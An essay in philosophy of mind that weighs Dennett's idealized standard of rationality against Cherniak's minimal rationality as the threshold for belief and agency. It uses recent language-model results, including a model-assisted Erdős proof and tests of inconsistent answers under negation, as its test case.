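# Minimal and ideal rationality as the threshold for agency in language models

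## Agency, personhood and why rationality is a condition of both

In the philosophy of mind, an agent is something that has beliefs and desires and acts on them. People often explain behaviour in these terms, saying, for example, that a woman took an umbrella because she wanted to stay dry and believed it would rain. The explanation only works if she is rational enough to connect the two. If the belief and the desire made her no more likely to take an umbrella, or to do anything else about the rain, an observer would have no reason to credit her with either. So philosophers have treated some degree of rationality as a condition for being an agent, and also for being a person, since persons are agents who meet further conditions. They disagree about how much rationality is required, and large language models make the disagreement pressing because they reason very well on some tasks and badly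 on others.

In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, entered an open problem into GPT-5.4 Pro, a language model made by OpenAI. Paul Erdős and two colleagues had posed the problem in 1966. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. They conjectured that if every member *a* of such a set is large, the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over all the members can exceed 1 only by a small amount, which shrinks to zero as the members grow. The best earlier bound was about 1.399. The model produced a new approach from a single prompt. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the mathematician Jared Lichtman, who had tried the problem himself, thought the raw output was quite poor, and experts had to work out what it meant. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev,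 Barreto and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea to prove the conjecture and several related results. Roughly, the method starts from a number and divides out factors at random until it reaches 1. A primitive set can contain at most one number on any such path, which limits the sum. OpenAI has since used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, the subject of Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*.

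The same month, Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.4 much easier questions. They used 350 short logic questions, each with four rewordings that either kept the right answer or changed it in a known way. The model answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but it got all five versions right in only 86.6% of the sets. Stacked negations caused the most errors, with the model getting at least one version wrong in half of the 50 sets built on them. Gu and Chen give the hypothetical example of a model that agrees that cats are mammals but answers "no" when asked whether it is *not* the case that it is *not* true that cats are mammals. Ordinary paraphrase also causes errors, at least in older models. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-4.1 scores 94.0% on the original wording of the questions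 but only 87.2% when it must answer every paraphrase correctly.

Gu and Chen did not test the Pro version that produced the proof, so the proof and the inconsistent answers came from closely related models, not a single system. Either way, the question is whether a model that answers this way believes that cats are mammals. Perhaps it does and merely makes mistakes with negation, as people do. Or perhaps a model that affirms and denies the same claim, depending on the wording, has no view on it.

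### What a language model is

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the function's weights, a very large set of numbers, first to predict text well and then to follow instructions and answer questions. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed and only the context changes, which is the text the model is processing in one conversation or task, including its own earlier output. Software picks the next piece according to the probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the function again. This step is called sampling, and because it involves chance, the same question can get different answers on different runs. (Gu and Chen set the randomness for GPT-5.4 to zero, so chance is a poor explanation of its conflicting answers.) Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a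 chain of thought, before they answer. These steps become part of the context, so the final answer can depend on them. A developer can also connect a model to tools, so that a program carries out the searches or computer commands the model writes and adds the results to the context. Engineers call a system built this way an "agent", whether or not it has beliefs and desires.

It is also unclear what would hold the beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, list three candidates from the literature: the base model, one instance of it (the model plus a particular context), and something in between, such as the model playing a certain persona. They let models reason for a while, split the process into separate branches, and compared the beliefs they elicited along each branch. The beliefs shifted appreciably during the reasoning. They conclude that, for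 some purposes, it makes more sense to ascribe a belief to a single instance than to the base model.

### Agents, beliefs and desires

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, asks how rational a creature must be to count as an agent, meaning a creature with a system of beliefs, desires and perceptions. He begins with Sherlock Holmes, who wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden. Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", and the opponent runs to rescue the photograph. Holmes predicted this from her desire to keep the photograph, her belief that fire would destroy it and the expectation that she would act accordingly, without needing a theory of her brain.

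In this kind of explanation, a belief is a state of taking something to be so, and a desire is a state of wanting something to be so. An agent's belief-desire set consists of all the beliefs and desires that an observer ascribes to it at one time. Cherniak calls an action apparently appropriate if, according to the agent's beliefs, it would tend to satisfy the agent's desires. The beliefs need not be true. When Sherlock Holmes stages a false fire alarm, Irene Adler runs to save a hidden photograph and so reveals where it is, but her action is still apparently appropriate because she believes there is a fire. Cherniak treats inferences as a kind of action, so an inference is apparently appropriate if, according to the agent's beliefs, drawing it would help the agent get what it wants.

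In *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), Daniel Dennett works with the wider class of intentional systems, which includes anything whose behaviour an observer can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. A chess computer qualifies because the best way to predict its next move is to suppose that it wants to win and knows the position. A potted ivy also qualifies, within very narrow limits, because someone who supposes that it "seeks" the light will correctly predict that it grows around the corner. Dennett knows this definition is permissive, but he would rather call the plant a degenerate, uninteresting intentional system than draw a line above which such ascriptions become objectively true.

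Cherniak wants beliefs to be more than a convenient way to predict behavior. He objects that if the only rationality conditions on belief were ones that no human could meet, no ascription of belief to a human could really be true, and beliefs would be useful myths. He still agrees with those who treat beliefs as a mere convenience that prediction is the test for having them. Prediction is also the test in a recent formula that Smolin and Wilder take from the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman, which says that to have certain beliefs and desires is just to act in ways that an observer can predict well enough by supposing that one has them and is rational. On any of these accounts, we find out whether GPT-5.4 believes that cats are mammals by seeing what else an observer can predict by ascribing that belief to it.

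### From agent to person

Dennett distinguishes two notions of a person that people mix together in ordinary speech. A metaphysical person is, roughly, an intelligent, conscious, feeling agent, and a moral person is an agent who is accountable and has both rights and responsibilities. Someone can lose moral personhood and keep most of what makes him a metaphysical person. When a society declares a man insane, for example, it stops holding him accountable and denies him most rights, but people still mostly deal with him as they would with anyone else.

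Dennett then takes six familiar claims about persons and defends each, on some interpretation, as a necessary condition of moral personhood:

1. **Rationality.** Persons are rational beings.
2. **Intentional predicates.** Persons are beings to which others ascribe psychological states, such as beliefs and desires.
3. **Stance.** Whether something is a person depends in part on the attitude others take toward it.
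4. **Reciprocity.** A person can return that attitude.
5. **Verbal communication.** A person can use language to communicate.
6. **A special kind of consciousness.** Persons are conscious in a way that other creatures are not, which some writers identify with self-consciousness.

Rationality, intentional predicates and stance depend on one another. When we treat the chess computer as an intentional system, we both ascribe beliefs and preferences to it and assume that it handles them rationally. Without that assumption, we could not use those beliefs and preferences to predict any particular move.

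Reciprocity also requires beliefs and desires about the beliefs and desires of others. Dennett describes a dog whose owner is sitting in the only chair she may sleep in. She scratches at the front door, and when he gets up to let her out, she runs back and takes the chair. She seems to have meant him to *believe* that she wanted to go out, but perhaps she had only learned that scratching brings him to the door. Dennett prefers the simpler ascription if it predicts her behaviour equally well.

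For verbal communication, he turns to the philosopher Paul Grice. On Grice's initial definition, to mean something by an utterance is to intend that the audience respond in a certain way, that they recognise this intention, and that they respond because they recognise it. A man who leaves broken china for his wife to find may want her to conclude that their daughter broke it, but he has not told her so, because his plan works whether or not she recognises his intention. A speaker must therefore intend that others recognise the speaker's own intentions, which is a sophisticated form of reciprocity.

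The special kind of consciousness comes last because Dennett explains it as communication turned inward. Following Elizabeth Anscombe, he argues that to be responsible for an action, someone must be aware of it in a way that lets them give reasons for it and be open to argument about it. Harry Frankfurt adds that persons care which of their desires move them to act. An addict, for example, may want the craving to stop moving them to act. To act on a wish like that, one has to question and persuade oneself much as one would another person, which Dennett holds requires the capacity for verbal communication. In a note, he says he thinks this capacity is also sufficient, but he does not argue for that there.

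The order of Dennett's conditions matters for language models because their most obvious ability, producing fluent prose, looks like verbal communication. On his account, fluency alone does not show that it is. One would also have to show that the system intends its readers to recognise its intentions. This presupposes that it has intentions, which again raises the question of whether it is rational. In 1976 Dennett denied that programmers communicated in Grice's sense with computers through Fortran, a programming language, because success did not depend on the machine's recognising what the programmer intended. He limited this claim to the computers of the time. A vague request to a chatbot is a harder case, since it succeeds only if the output fits what the user wanted.

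Even together, Dennett's six conditions do not separate persons from everything else, because he thinks the concept of a person is an ideal that human beings only approximate. Strictly interpreted, the conditions would exclude everyone, and any lower "passing grade" would be arbitrary. The threshold for agency is the lowest in this order. Something without enough rationality to have beliefs cannot be a person, but something with beliefs may be no more a person than the dog is. Whether persons also need to be *more* rational than other agents is a further dispute.

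### Having beliefs and being open to criticism

Philosophers use "rational" in two easily confused ways. In the constitutive use, some rationality is part of what it takes to have beliefs at all. In the critical use, rationality is a norm, and someone who falls short of it still has beliefs but is open to criticism.

Fink's *A constitutive account of 'rationality requires'* illustrates the critical use. A traveller intends to fly to Rome and believes that she must buy a ticket, but does not intend to buy one. She has broken a requirement of rationality, and Fink is inclined to think that this warrants criticism, but nobody would conclude that she has no beliefs or intentions. For the constitutive use, Fink cites Cherniak, who holds that a subject must be disposed to satisfy some basic requirements reliably before anyone can ascribe agency to it. Fink's title uses "constitutive" in a different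 sense, to refer to what makes a requirement apply to someone.

Cherniak keeps both uses and requires different inferences for each. To be beyond criticism, a believer must make every sound inference that is feasible given her time and abilities and that seems useful given her beliefs and desires. She should also make no others, because deducing trivialities would waste her life and probably shorten it. To have beliefs at all, she needs to make only some of the useful inferences. Suppose a mathematician established a while ago that *p* implies *q* and has just proved *p*. She needs *q* to finish another proof but has not yet put the two results together. She ought to infer *q*, and a colleague could fairly point that out, but she still believes *p*.

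In Cherniak's view, Dennett and Donald Davidson, another philosopher who ties belief to rationality, blur the distinction between rationality as an ideal for believers and rationality as a condition for having beliefs. Perfect rationality makes sense as an ideal, which makes it seem more plausible as a condition. Dennett's essay gives some support to this charge. He calls truth and consistency norms for belief, and he also writes that the more irrational a thing proves to be, the weaker the grounds for ascribing *any* beliefs to it. On that view, a logical error counts against a believer and is also some evidence that the thing has no beliefs at all.

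GPT-5.4's trouble with stacked negations is a fault in the critical sense, but the model can largely avoid it when it reasons more. Gu and Chen found that turning the reasoning setting to high raised the share of negation families the model got entirely right from 50% to 94%, but lowered the share from 92% to 20% for questions about "all" and "some". Whether such faults also count against the model's having beliefs depends on which standard of rationality is constitutive of belief.

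### The two standards

An ideally rational agent carries out every apparently appropriate action and inference, and removes every inconsistency among its beliefs. When Dennett ascribes beliefs to something, he starts by assuming that it is ideally rational, then revises that assumption downward where its behaviour falls short.

A minimally rational agent carries out some, but not necessarily all, of the apparently appropriate actions and inferences, and removes some of the inconsistencies among its beliefs. Cherniak treats this as a necessary but not sufficient condition for having beliefs and desires. He also requires "negative rationality", which means that the agent must not attempt too many actions that are inappropriate given its beliefs and desires.

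## Dennett's standard: assume ideal rationality and correct downward

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett starts from ideal rationality because he thinks observers cannot predict anything from beliefs and desires without assuming it. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) makes the case with a chess-playing computer and an opponent who wants to predict its next move. She can choose among three methods, which he calls stances.

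Using the physical stance, she predicts the machine's reply from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, she could trace the effects of her move through the circuits to the printed reply, but there are far too many variables for anyone to do this. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when they predict that a computer will not respond because it is unplugged.

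From the design stance, she ignores the physical details and works from what each part is supposed to do. If she knows the program, she can follow its instructions to predict the move, and she will be right as long as nothing breaks. She does not have to assume the program plays well.

The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The opponent's best hope was to take the intentional stance and ask what move would be most rational, given the computer's goals, the rules of chess and the information the computer has. The best move may be different if the computer has information that its opponent cannot see four moves ahead and has a weakness for trading knights and bishops.

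These predictions are precarious because she may ascribe the wrong goals or information, the position may have no single best move, or the computer may be better than she is at finding it. The program may also have a weakness, which she cannot foresee from this stance because she assumes the design is optimal. Still, the method works often enough to be useful, and she can switch to another stance when it suits her better. A programmer improving the computer would use the design stance, and someone repairing it would use the physical stance.

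The information and goals play the same role here as beliefs and desires. In Dennett's view, whether the computer *really* has beliefs makes no difference to the predictions. Someone who prefers the term "information store" will predict the same move.

### Why beliefs alone predict nothing

Dennett's main argument for assuming rationality takes up one long sentence. With an unstated step filled in, it goes like this:

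1. An observer ascribes the beliefs *p*, *q* and *r* to something in order to predict what it will do.
2. What it does depends on the conclusions it draws from those beliefs, as well as on the beliefs themselves.
3. Unless the observer supposes that it believes what follows from *p*, *q* and *r*, it might hold all three and still do something utterly stupid.
4. If the observer cannot rule that out, the ascription has no predictive power.
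5. So ascribing beliefs helps with prediction only if the observer also supposes that the thing believes what follows from them.

His example is a mouse that can see a cat waiting at the mousehole on the left and cheese at the one on the right. Everyone expects it to go right. To predict this, we ascribe to the mouse a desire to get the cheese and avoid the cat. We also ascribe two beliefs to it, that there is a cat to the left and that if there is a cat to the left, it had better not go left. The mouse must also infer from these beliefs that it had better not go left, since it could hold both without making the inference and walk into the cat. Logicians call this inference modus ponens, which derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B".

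This does not mean that the mouse has to think about logic. An observer can ascribe to it the belief "if there is a cat to the left, I had better not go left" and modus ponens as a rule. Or she can leave out that belief and ascribe a rule that leads directly from "there is a cat to the left" to "I had better not go left". The prediction is the same either way, so Dennett lets observers ascribe many logical beliefs and a few rules, or many rules and few or no logical beliefs. But they cannot replace every rule with a belief, a point he takes from Lewis Carroll. Something with beliefs and no rules would need another belief about what follows from its beliefs, then another about what follows from those, and so on forever.

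Read literally, the argument requires deductive closure, which means that a set of beliefs contains every logical consequence of its members. But the mouse needs only one very short inference. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, point out that ascribing beliefs would still have some predictive value if a creature that believed *p* and *if p then q* went on to believe *q* only, say, 87% of the time. They add that prediction could at most require an agent to draw the conclusions it believes matter to its plans, and they think even this is too strong to be realistic. Similarly, a weather forecaster who cannot rule out rain can still give a useful forecast. Step 4 is therefore too strong, and the argument supports a good deal of rationality but not closure.

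Fodor and Lepore also argue that some good predictions depend on expecting irrationality. Suppose a chess player always falls for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. His opponent can predict that he will fall for the next one without knowing what is wrong with his planning. They say she needs only a reliable regularity, whether or not it is rational. A defender of Dennett could answer that the trap only works if the player otherwise plays sensibly. Fodor and Lepore reply that this claim still needs an argument. It is plausible for the chess player, who has to be following the rules and trying to win, but nobody needs to assume that he sees every consequence of his position.

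### How exceptions lead back to the design stance

Dennett says that when a prediction about a person fails, we usually first suppose that the person did not hear, does not know English or cares more about something else. If those explanations fail, we lower our estimate of the person's rationality, as a chess player who starts with a high regard for a computer lowers it after finding flaws in its play.

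Dennett considers a creature that follows modus ponens on some subjects and not on others. He would remove modus ponens from its rules and ascribe a separate rule for each subject on which it does draw the conclusion. Such a creature might reason well about predators and badly about food. It believes that a hawk is overhead and that if a hawk is overhead it should hide, so it hides. It also believes that the berries in front of it are red and that red berries are poisonous, but it eats them anyway. An observer can ascribe one rule for hawks and another for snakes, and leave out berries. But when the creature meets a new subject, such as thin ice, she can't predict from its beliefs what it will do. She has to see what it does, then add another rule or exception.

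As the exceptions accumulate, she can no longer count on the creature's beliefs, desires and actions to fit together. Eventually she is predicting from a list of how it responds to various situations, which is the design stance. Dennett thinks something similar occasionally happens between people. If a patient obsessively resists every suggestion, an asylum attendant may manage him by exploiting that pattern rather than by reasoning with him. Language models are more reliable on some kinds of question than on others, and it is an empirical matter whether the design stance predicts them better too.

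Something can have beliefs even if it also has a good design-stance explanation. Dennett thinks psychologists should look for such explanations even when their subjects reason perfectly well, because explaining behaviour by rationality leaves the rationality unexplained. He compares this to taking out a loan. A theorist who says that one part of the brain sends a "message" to another has borrowed the intelligence needed to read it, and must eventually repay the loan by describing a mechanism. So a chess program can be an intentional system even if an engineer can explain how it works, though failed intentional predictions would count against its being one.

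### A high starting assumption and a low bar

In the same paper, Dennett says that a system need not be ideally rational to be an intentional system. An ideally rational system would believe every logical truth, but any actual system is imperfect, so we don't have to ascribe all of them to it. We still ascribe beliefs to the mouse after tricking it into a stupid one. We hedge our ascriptions more as behaviour becomes less adaptable. For example, a duckling follows the first moving thing it sees after hatching, and we are inclined to put "believes" in quotation marks when we say it believes this is its mother.

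The potted ivy that grows towards the light is lower still. Dennett also describes how a small fire under an apple tree in late autumn can "trick" it into "thinking" it is spring, so that it blossoms. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) adds clams, thermostats and lightning, which an electrician explained by saying that it wants to find the best way to the ground. But its definition is more demanding, because a true believer is something whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously", whereas in 1971 it was enough for the strategy to work at least sometimes.

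An observer therefore starts by assuming ideal rationality, but a system can fall short of it and still qualify as an intentional system. The ivy makes few mistakes, partly because it has so few beliefs. A person has vastly more beliefs, and so many more ways to be inconsistent, but is a far richer intentional system. Ranking the two by how many times they depart from the ideal would wrongly place the ivy above the person.

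Some philosophers sympathetic to Dennett think his bar is too low. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett proposes a "unity condition", under which we may legitimately ascribe beliefs and desires only when doing so brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. A mouse might run, climb or gnaw through a box to get cheese, and its desire for cheese connects these movements. A thermostat only switches a boiler on and off, so it has no varied behaviour for a desire to connect. The condition raises the bar by requiring the ascription to explain varied behaviour, without requiring the system to be more logical.

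### The challenge to any lower standard

If no actual system is ideally rational, we might try to say how much rationality is enough. In 1971 Dennett doubted that anyone could do this in a principled way. His example is a man who sincerely claims to hold two contradictory beliefs. We can insist that the man is rational and deny that he means what he says, or take him at his word and credit him with an irrational set of beliefs. Dennett thinks neither position is stable. Users face much the same choice with a language model that both affirms and denies that cats are mammals.

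We could try to solve this by setting a minimum standard of consistency and accepting what the man says if he meets it, but we could not choose that standard by introspection or from facts about his brain. Introspection would not help because the standard is supposed to determine which of his reports about himself to accept. A neuroscientist might be able to predict every sentence he would assent to, but she would still have to decide whether she had found his beliefs or merely "assent-inducers". In Dennett's view, that would depend on how consistent, reasonable and true the sentences were, so she would already need the standard.

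He also gives a more formal version, which he credits to John Vickers. For any system *S*, let *T* be the set of transformations that take one of its beliefs to another. Anyone who knows that *S* believes *p* can then use *T* to work out what else *S* believes. *T* contains every valid transformation if *S* is ideally rational and fewer if *S* is an actual system, but it cannot be empty, because then *S* would not be an intentional system. Dennett asks what reason anyone could have for choosing one set between these extremes as *the* set for belief.

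Dennett compares fixing a permissible level of error to adding an Official Tolerance Rule to chess, under which a game with no more than *k* illegal moves is still a legal game. Suppose a population of poor players makes an average of three illegal moves per game without noticing. We would say they are playing ordinary chess and getting away with mistakes, not playing a different game in which *k* is 3. Likewise, someone who refuses to accept a consequence of his beliefs is open to criticism, and cannot defend himself by saying that believers only have to accept some consequences.

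The chess analogy works well against anyone who wants to make errors permissible, but it is much weaker against a minimum condition for having beliefs. Someone who makes three illegal moves in a game is still playing chess, but someone who pushes the pieces around at random is not, even though nobody can say exactly how many illegal moves separate the two. The rules of chess are the same in both cases. So the analogy leaves room for Cherniak's distinction between what believers ought to do and what they must do to have beliefs at all.

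### Davidson on preferences

Donald Davidson also treats coherence as a condition of ascribing mental states. Under his principle of charity, roughly, we can interpret someone only if we take most of their beliefs to be true and consistent by our own standards. The coherence he requires includes transitive preferences, meaning that someone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* also prefers *a* to *c*.

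Suppose a woman seems to prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, all at once. Her preferences don't help us predict which drink she will take when offered all three, because for each drink there is another that she prefers. Davidson thinks we could not clearly say what would convince us that she had all three preferences at the same time. She might have changed her mind between choices, or we might have misunderstood what she was choosing between. He compares this with measuring length, where we could not assign lengths to objects if "longer than" were not transitive.

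The comparison is most convincing for someone whose preferences are incoherent throughout. If the woman ranks hundreds of other things sensibly, we could say that she has no stable ranking of these three drinks and still attribute the other preferences to her. Davidson's emphasis on a coherent background allows for such local failures. For Dennett, too, the mouse's one stupid belief is not a problem as long as most of its behaviour makes sense. Davidson uses charity to argue that there are no psychological laws. Fodor and Lepore object because, on their view, such laws are what would let us predict people without assuming that they are rational.

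### Stich's objection

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) argues that the idealization fails for real people. If beliefs are what an ideally rational system would have, we can no longer describe ordinary mistakes. An astronaut might send his craft into a spin by setting the controls wrongly, either because he made an error calculating the setting by hand or because he forgot to allow for the gravity of a nearby asteroid that he could see through the window. Both explanations make sense, but neither could apply to someone who believed every consequence of his beliefs.

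The same goes for desires. Smith knows that chocolate gives him a week of painful hives, but he buys a chocolate bar and eats it. An ideal system would have only the desires it ought to have, so on Stich's reading of Dennett we could not say that Smith wanted the chocolate.

Stich finds two responses in Dennett's writings. On one, the "hard line", we keep the ideal of rationality and move to the design stance when someone departs from it badly enough. Stich thinks this is wrong about what people do. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, he first supposes the boy is not yet very good at sums, rather than that the boy thinks quarters are worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him.

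He accepts that more blatant failures are different. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop an operation that leads to an explosion. His data entailed an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a sign of trouble, but he has a good excuse, because nobody could have known of the entailment until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. Otto has memorised the instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashes. He sees the light and remembers the instruction but does nothing, and later says that evacuating never occurred to him. We would look for a hidden motive, because we cannot imagine ourselves failing in this way. Under deductive closure, the two cases are alike, since both men failed to draw a consequence of what they believed.

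The hard line also draws on evolution. Dennett argued in 1971 that natural selection favours creatures whose beliefs are mostly true and whose behaviour suits their environment, so it is reasonable to start by assuming they are rational. Stich replied that selection favours *useful* beliefs, which may be false. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to treat all similar foods as poisonous, even if most of them are safe. An invalid method of reasoning can also give the right answer most of the time in an animal's usual environment.

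On the "soft line", observers start with the ideal theory, add specific failures of memory or reasoning, and see which version best predicts a given person. Stich prefers this, but would drop the ideal altogether. He thinks we ascribe beliefs by comparing other people with ourselves. When we say that someone believes it is raining, we mean that they are in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "It is raining" sincerely. Part of that similarity lies in the inferences they would draw. This explains why the boy's mistake is easy to understand and Otto's is not. It would also make it hard to ascribe beliefs to a language model that solved difficult problems and made mistakes no human would make.

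Stich's alternative has its own problem. Fodor and Lepore describe a three-year-old who hears his father talk about the analytic/synthetic distinction, a technical idea in philosophy. The child may well think that his father has beliefs about it that the child himself could not express. But if a belief is a state like the one that would make the *child* say something, there is nothing for this thought to be about.

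### Dennett's reply

In *Making Sense of Ourselves*, his 1981 reply to Stich, Dennett uses "rational" as a general term of approval for ways of thinking. He does not tie it to any one system of logic, and he says he does not mean deductive closure or perfect consistency. He also returns to the boy at the lemonade stand who gives the wrong change. When we point out the mistake, we expect the boy to be surprised and embarrassed and to hand over the missing money, because we credit him with knowing how to do the sum and wanting to be honest. But according to Dennett, we cannot say exactly what the boy believed while he was counting out the change, because no description of his beliefs at that moment makes good sense of what he did.

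This is a better answer than the hard line, because it explains why we can predict so much about someone who has just made an error. But it concedes a good deal to Stich. "He is bad at sums" is a useful explanation even if we cannot identify every belief behind the mistake, and it may be all a customer needs to know.

In a passage of *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* (1981) that Stich quotes, Dennett also concedes that people learn from experience what others tend to believe, want and get wrong, and that they use these generalizations to correct their ascriptions. He still insists that these generalizations are added to a normative framework. A parent may learn from experience that her son forgets to carry the one when he adds, but she describes this as a mistake because she knows what the answer should be.

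### Agents with limited time and memory

Dennett does not say how to correct downward from ideal rationality. Jago argues in *Belief and Bounded Rationality* that this is a serious problem for agents with limited time and memory, which includes everyone. For example, a student may believe that she should answer the questions in a logic exam and give the answers she believes to be true. If she also believes everything that follows from what she has learned, we should predict a perfect score. Jago proposes that we should not ascribe a belief to someone whose cognitive limits prevent them from assenting to it. The student does not yet believe the remaining consequences, but they are *commitments*, meaning that she ought to accept them or revise one of her beliefs.

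He then tries two ways of subtracting from the ideal. One is based on work by Jaakko Hintikka, who measured logical skill by a number *d*. Someone with skill *d* recognises every valid sentence with up to *d* nested quantifiers (words such as "every" and "some"), but may get more complex ones wrong. This measure doesn't limit reasoning without quantifiers, so even a weak reasoner would believe every logical truth that contains none, however long. It also assigns a person the same skill on every subject, although a mathematician who has worked on one theorem for months can follow much more complicated reasoning there than elsewhere.

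The other approach arranges beliefs in a network, with those that come directly from experience at the base, and removes the ones that take the most steps to reach. This also wrongly assumes that a person reasons equally far in every direction. Because a person can often reach the same belief by several routes, the network may not show how much reasoning she did.

Jago concludes that we should add inferences instead of removing them. We begin with what an agent says she accepts and what she has directly experienced, and call this set *B*<sub>0</sub>. Each step adds one conclusion that a rule of inference allows, and the possible sequences of steps form a branching tree. We then look for the smallest number of steps, δ, that explains the agent's behaviour. If a woman believes that black clouds mean rain and that umbrellas keep people dry, sees black clouds and wants to stay dry, she needs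 only a few steps to decide to take an umbrella. We have no reason to add that she can solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. Because people reason further on some subjects than on others, Jago also leaves out branches that are off topic.

This partly answers the 1971 challenge, since the behaviour we are trying to explain guides the choice of δ, but it does not give one minimum for all believers. Jago accepts that the choice depends on our purposes and may not be precise, and that under this method someone can count as believing *p* and *if p then q* without believing *q*. He thinks we can tolerate this for the same reason we tolerate a vague boundary between red and orange.

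### How ideal is the mature view?

By the time of *True Believers*, Dennett requires much less than deductive closure. Observers still start by assuming that people believe everything their beliefs imply and hold no contradictory pairs of beliefs. But he explains that a system only needs to be rational enough to reach the implications that matter to what it is doing at the moment. He sets aside the problem of finite reasoners there and, in the later printing, refers readers to Cherniak.

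"Idealized" accurately describes how Dennett has observers begin and identify mistakes, but not how rational he thinks a believer must be. Jago's objection still applies to the procedure, because Dennett gives no general method for deciding what to subtract, and the starting point matters most when there is little evidence. Someone following Dennett credits an agent with a relevant inference until the agent fails to make it, whereas someone following Jago credits it with only as many steps as are needed to explain what it has already done.

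Language models illustrate this difference. An observer who starts by assuming ideal rationality and has seen the Erdős proof would expect a closely related model to handle a few stacked negations. After seeing GPT-5.4's errors in Gu and Chen's tests, she would have to lower her estimate of its ability to handle negation, but Dennett's procedure gives her no way to work out how much to lower her estimate for anything else.

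## Cherniak's standard: some useful inferences, not all

Cherniak sets conditions on action, inference and consistency that anything with beliefs and desires must meet. He never assumes ideal rationality, so he does not have to work out how much to subtract from it. Each condition has an ideal counterpart that he thinks philosophers had mostly taken for granted. The entries in this table describe what an agent with a particular belief-desire set would do.

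| | Minimal condition | Ideal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Action | It would attempt some of the apparently appropriate actions, though perhaps not all. | It would carry out every apparently appropriate action. |
| Inference | It would draw some of the sound, apparently appropriate inferences from its beliefs, though perhaps not all. | It would draw every sound, apparently appropriate inference. |
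| Consistency | If inconsistencies arose among its beliefs, it would remove some of them, though perhaps not all. | It would remove any inconsistency that arose. |

In Cherniak's usage, an inference is sound if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the premises are false. He derives the conditions on inference and consistency from his condition on action. An agent that drew no useful conclusions from its beliefs could act on them only by luck. If it tolerated every inconsistency, then for any belief we ascribed to it, it might also hold a conflicting one and act on that instead. The same is true of hidden inconsistencies. Someone who believes *p*, *if p then q* and *not q* has not contradicted herself openly, but we can't tell which of the three she will act on.

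To make a useful inference, an agent has to choose one and carry it out. Cherniak therefore requires it to try some of the useful inferences and to succeed at some of those it tries. An agent could make only valid inferences and still choose badly. Cherniak imagines a creature that supposedly believes *p* and spends its time deducing "*p* and *p*", then "*p* and *p* and *p*", and so on. Every step is valid, but none helps the creature decide what to do, so he denies that it has beliefs. An agent can't always reason about which inference to make next, because it would also have to choose the inferences in that reasoning. Cherniak thinks many of these choices must come from habit and natural selection.

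### The argument by elimination

Cherniak starts from the fact that we can often predict what people will do from their beliefs and desires. He argues that we couldn't do this if having beliefs required either no rationality or ideal rationality, so the requirement must lie somewhere in between.

Cherniak's example of a theory with no rationality requirement is the assent theory, on which people believe all and only the statements they would affirm. A man might affirm that fire burns, that his hand is in the fire and that he hates pain, and then leave his hand where it is. The assent theory lets us predict what he will say when we ask him about fire, but nothing else he does.

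Ideal rationality fails as a standard because every actual creature has limited time and memory. Cherniak calls this the "finitary predicament". Even a creature that could use all the resources of the galaxy until the heat death of the universe would be finite, and it could not reach some useful conclusions.

The argument against the assent theory assumes that only rationality could connect beliefs to behaviour. Fodor and Lepore's example of a chess player who always falls for knight forks suggests otherwise. His opponent can exploit this regularity, which has nothing to do with rationality, but only after she has noticed it. Holmes, by contrast, correctly predicted what Irene Adler would do about a smoke bomb and a hidden photograph, though he had probably never seen anyone in that situation before. It is hard to see how he could have done this without assuming that she would put her beliefs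 together sensibly.

Even if the argument succeeds, it leaves a very wide range between the two extremes, from creatures that make only a few useful inferences in their lives to creatures that make all but a few.

### Three objections to the ideal conditions

Cherniak's first objection is that we do not use the ideal conditions when we ascribe beliefs. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 8 is the sum of 3 and 5. Many people have wanted all their lives to know whether it follows from the accepted axioms of number theory, but as of 1981 nobody had found out. Cherniak has in mind the second-order axioms, which make claims about all sets of numbers as well as about numbers. These settle every question of arithmetic, so either the conjecture or its negation follows from them. Everyone who accepted the axioms and wanted the answer had therefore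 missed a consequence that mattered to them. The ideal inference condition implies that none of these people believed the axioms, which nobody would accept.

He also argues that adopting the ideal conditions would end most prediction of human behaviour, and he calls this refusal to predict "a sulk because of human finitude". We would have to say that no human being has beliefs, then try to predict people from their neurons or their past responses to stimuli, which isn't feasible.

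Finally, it would be irrational for a finite agent even to try to meet these conditions. Someone trying to survive a flood shouldn't spend her time making sure that all her beliefs are consistent. Suppose those beliefs involve only 100 independent statements. A truth table, which lists every combination of true and false, would have 2<sup>100</sup> rows, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. At a billion rows a second, checking them would take about 40 trillion years. Faster methods often work, but nobody knows one that is fast in every case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, some epistemologists conclude that because a complete check is impossible, full consistency isn't even the right norm for human beliefs.

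An economist might reply that every science idealizes. Physicists treat gas molecules as perfectly elastic points, and their predictions are close enough for most purposes. The strength of this reply depends on whether we can undo the idealization. Someone who has ignored air resistance can add it back into the calculation, and the less resistance there is, the less difference it makes. But some idealizations leave out structure that a theory needs to describe its subject at all, and we can't undo those in the same way.

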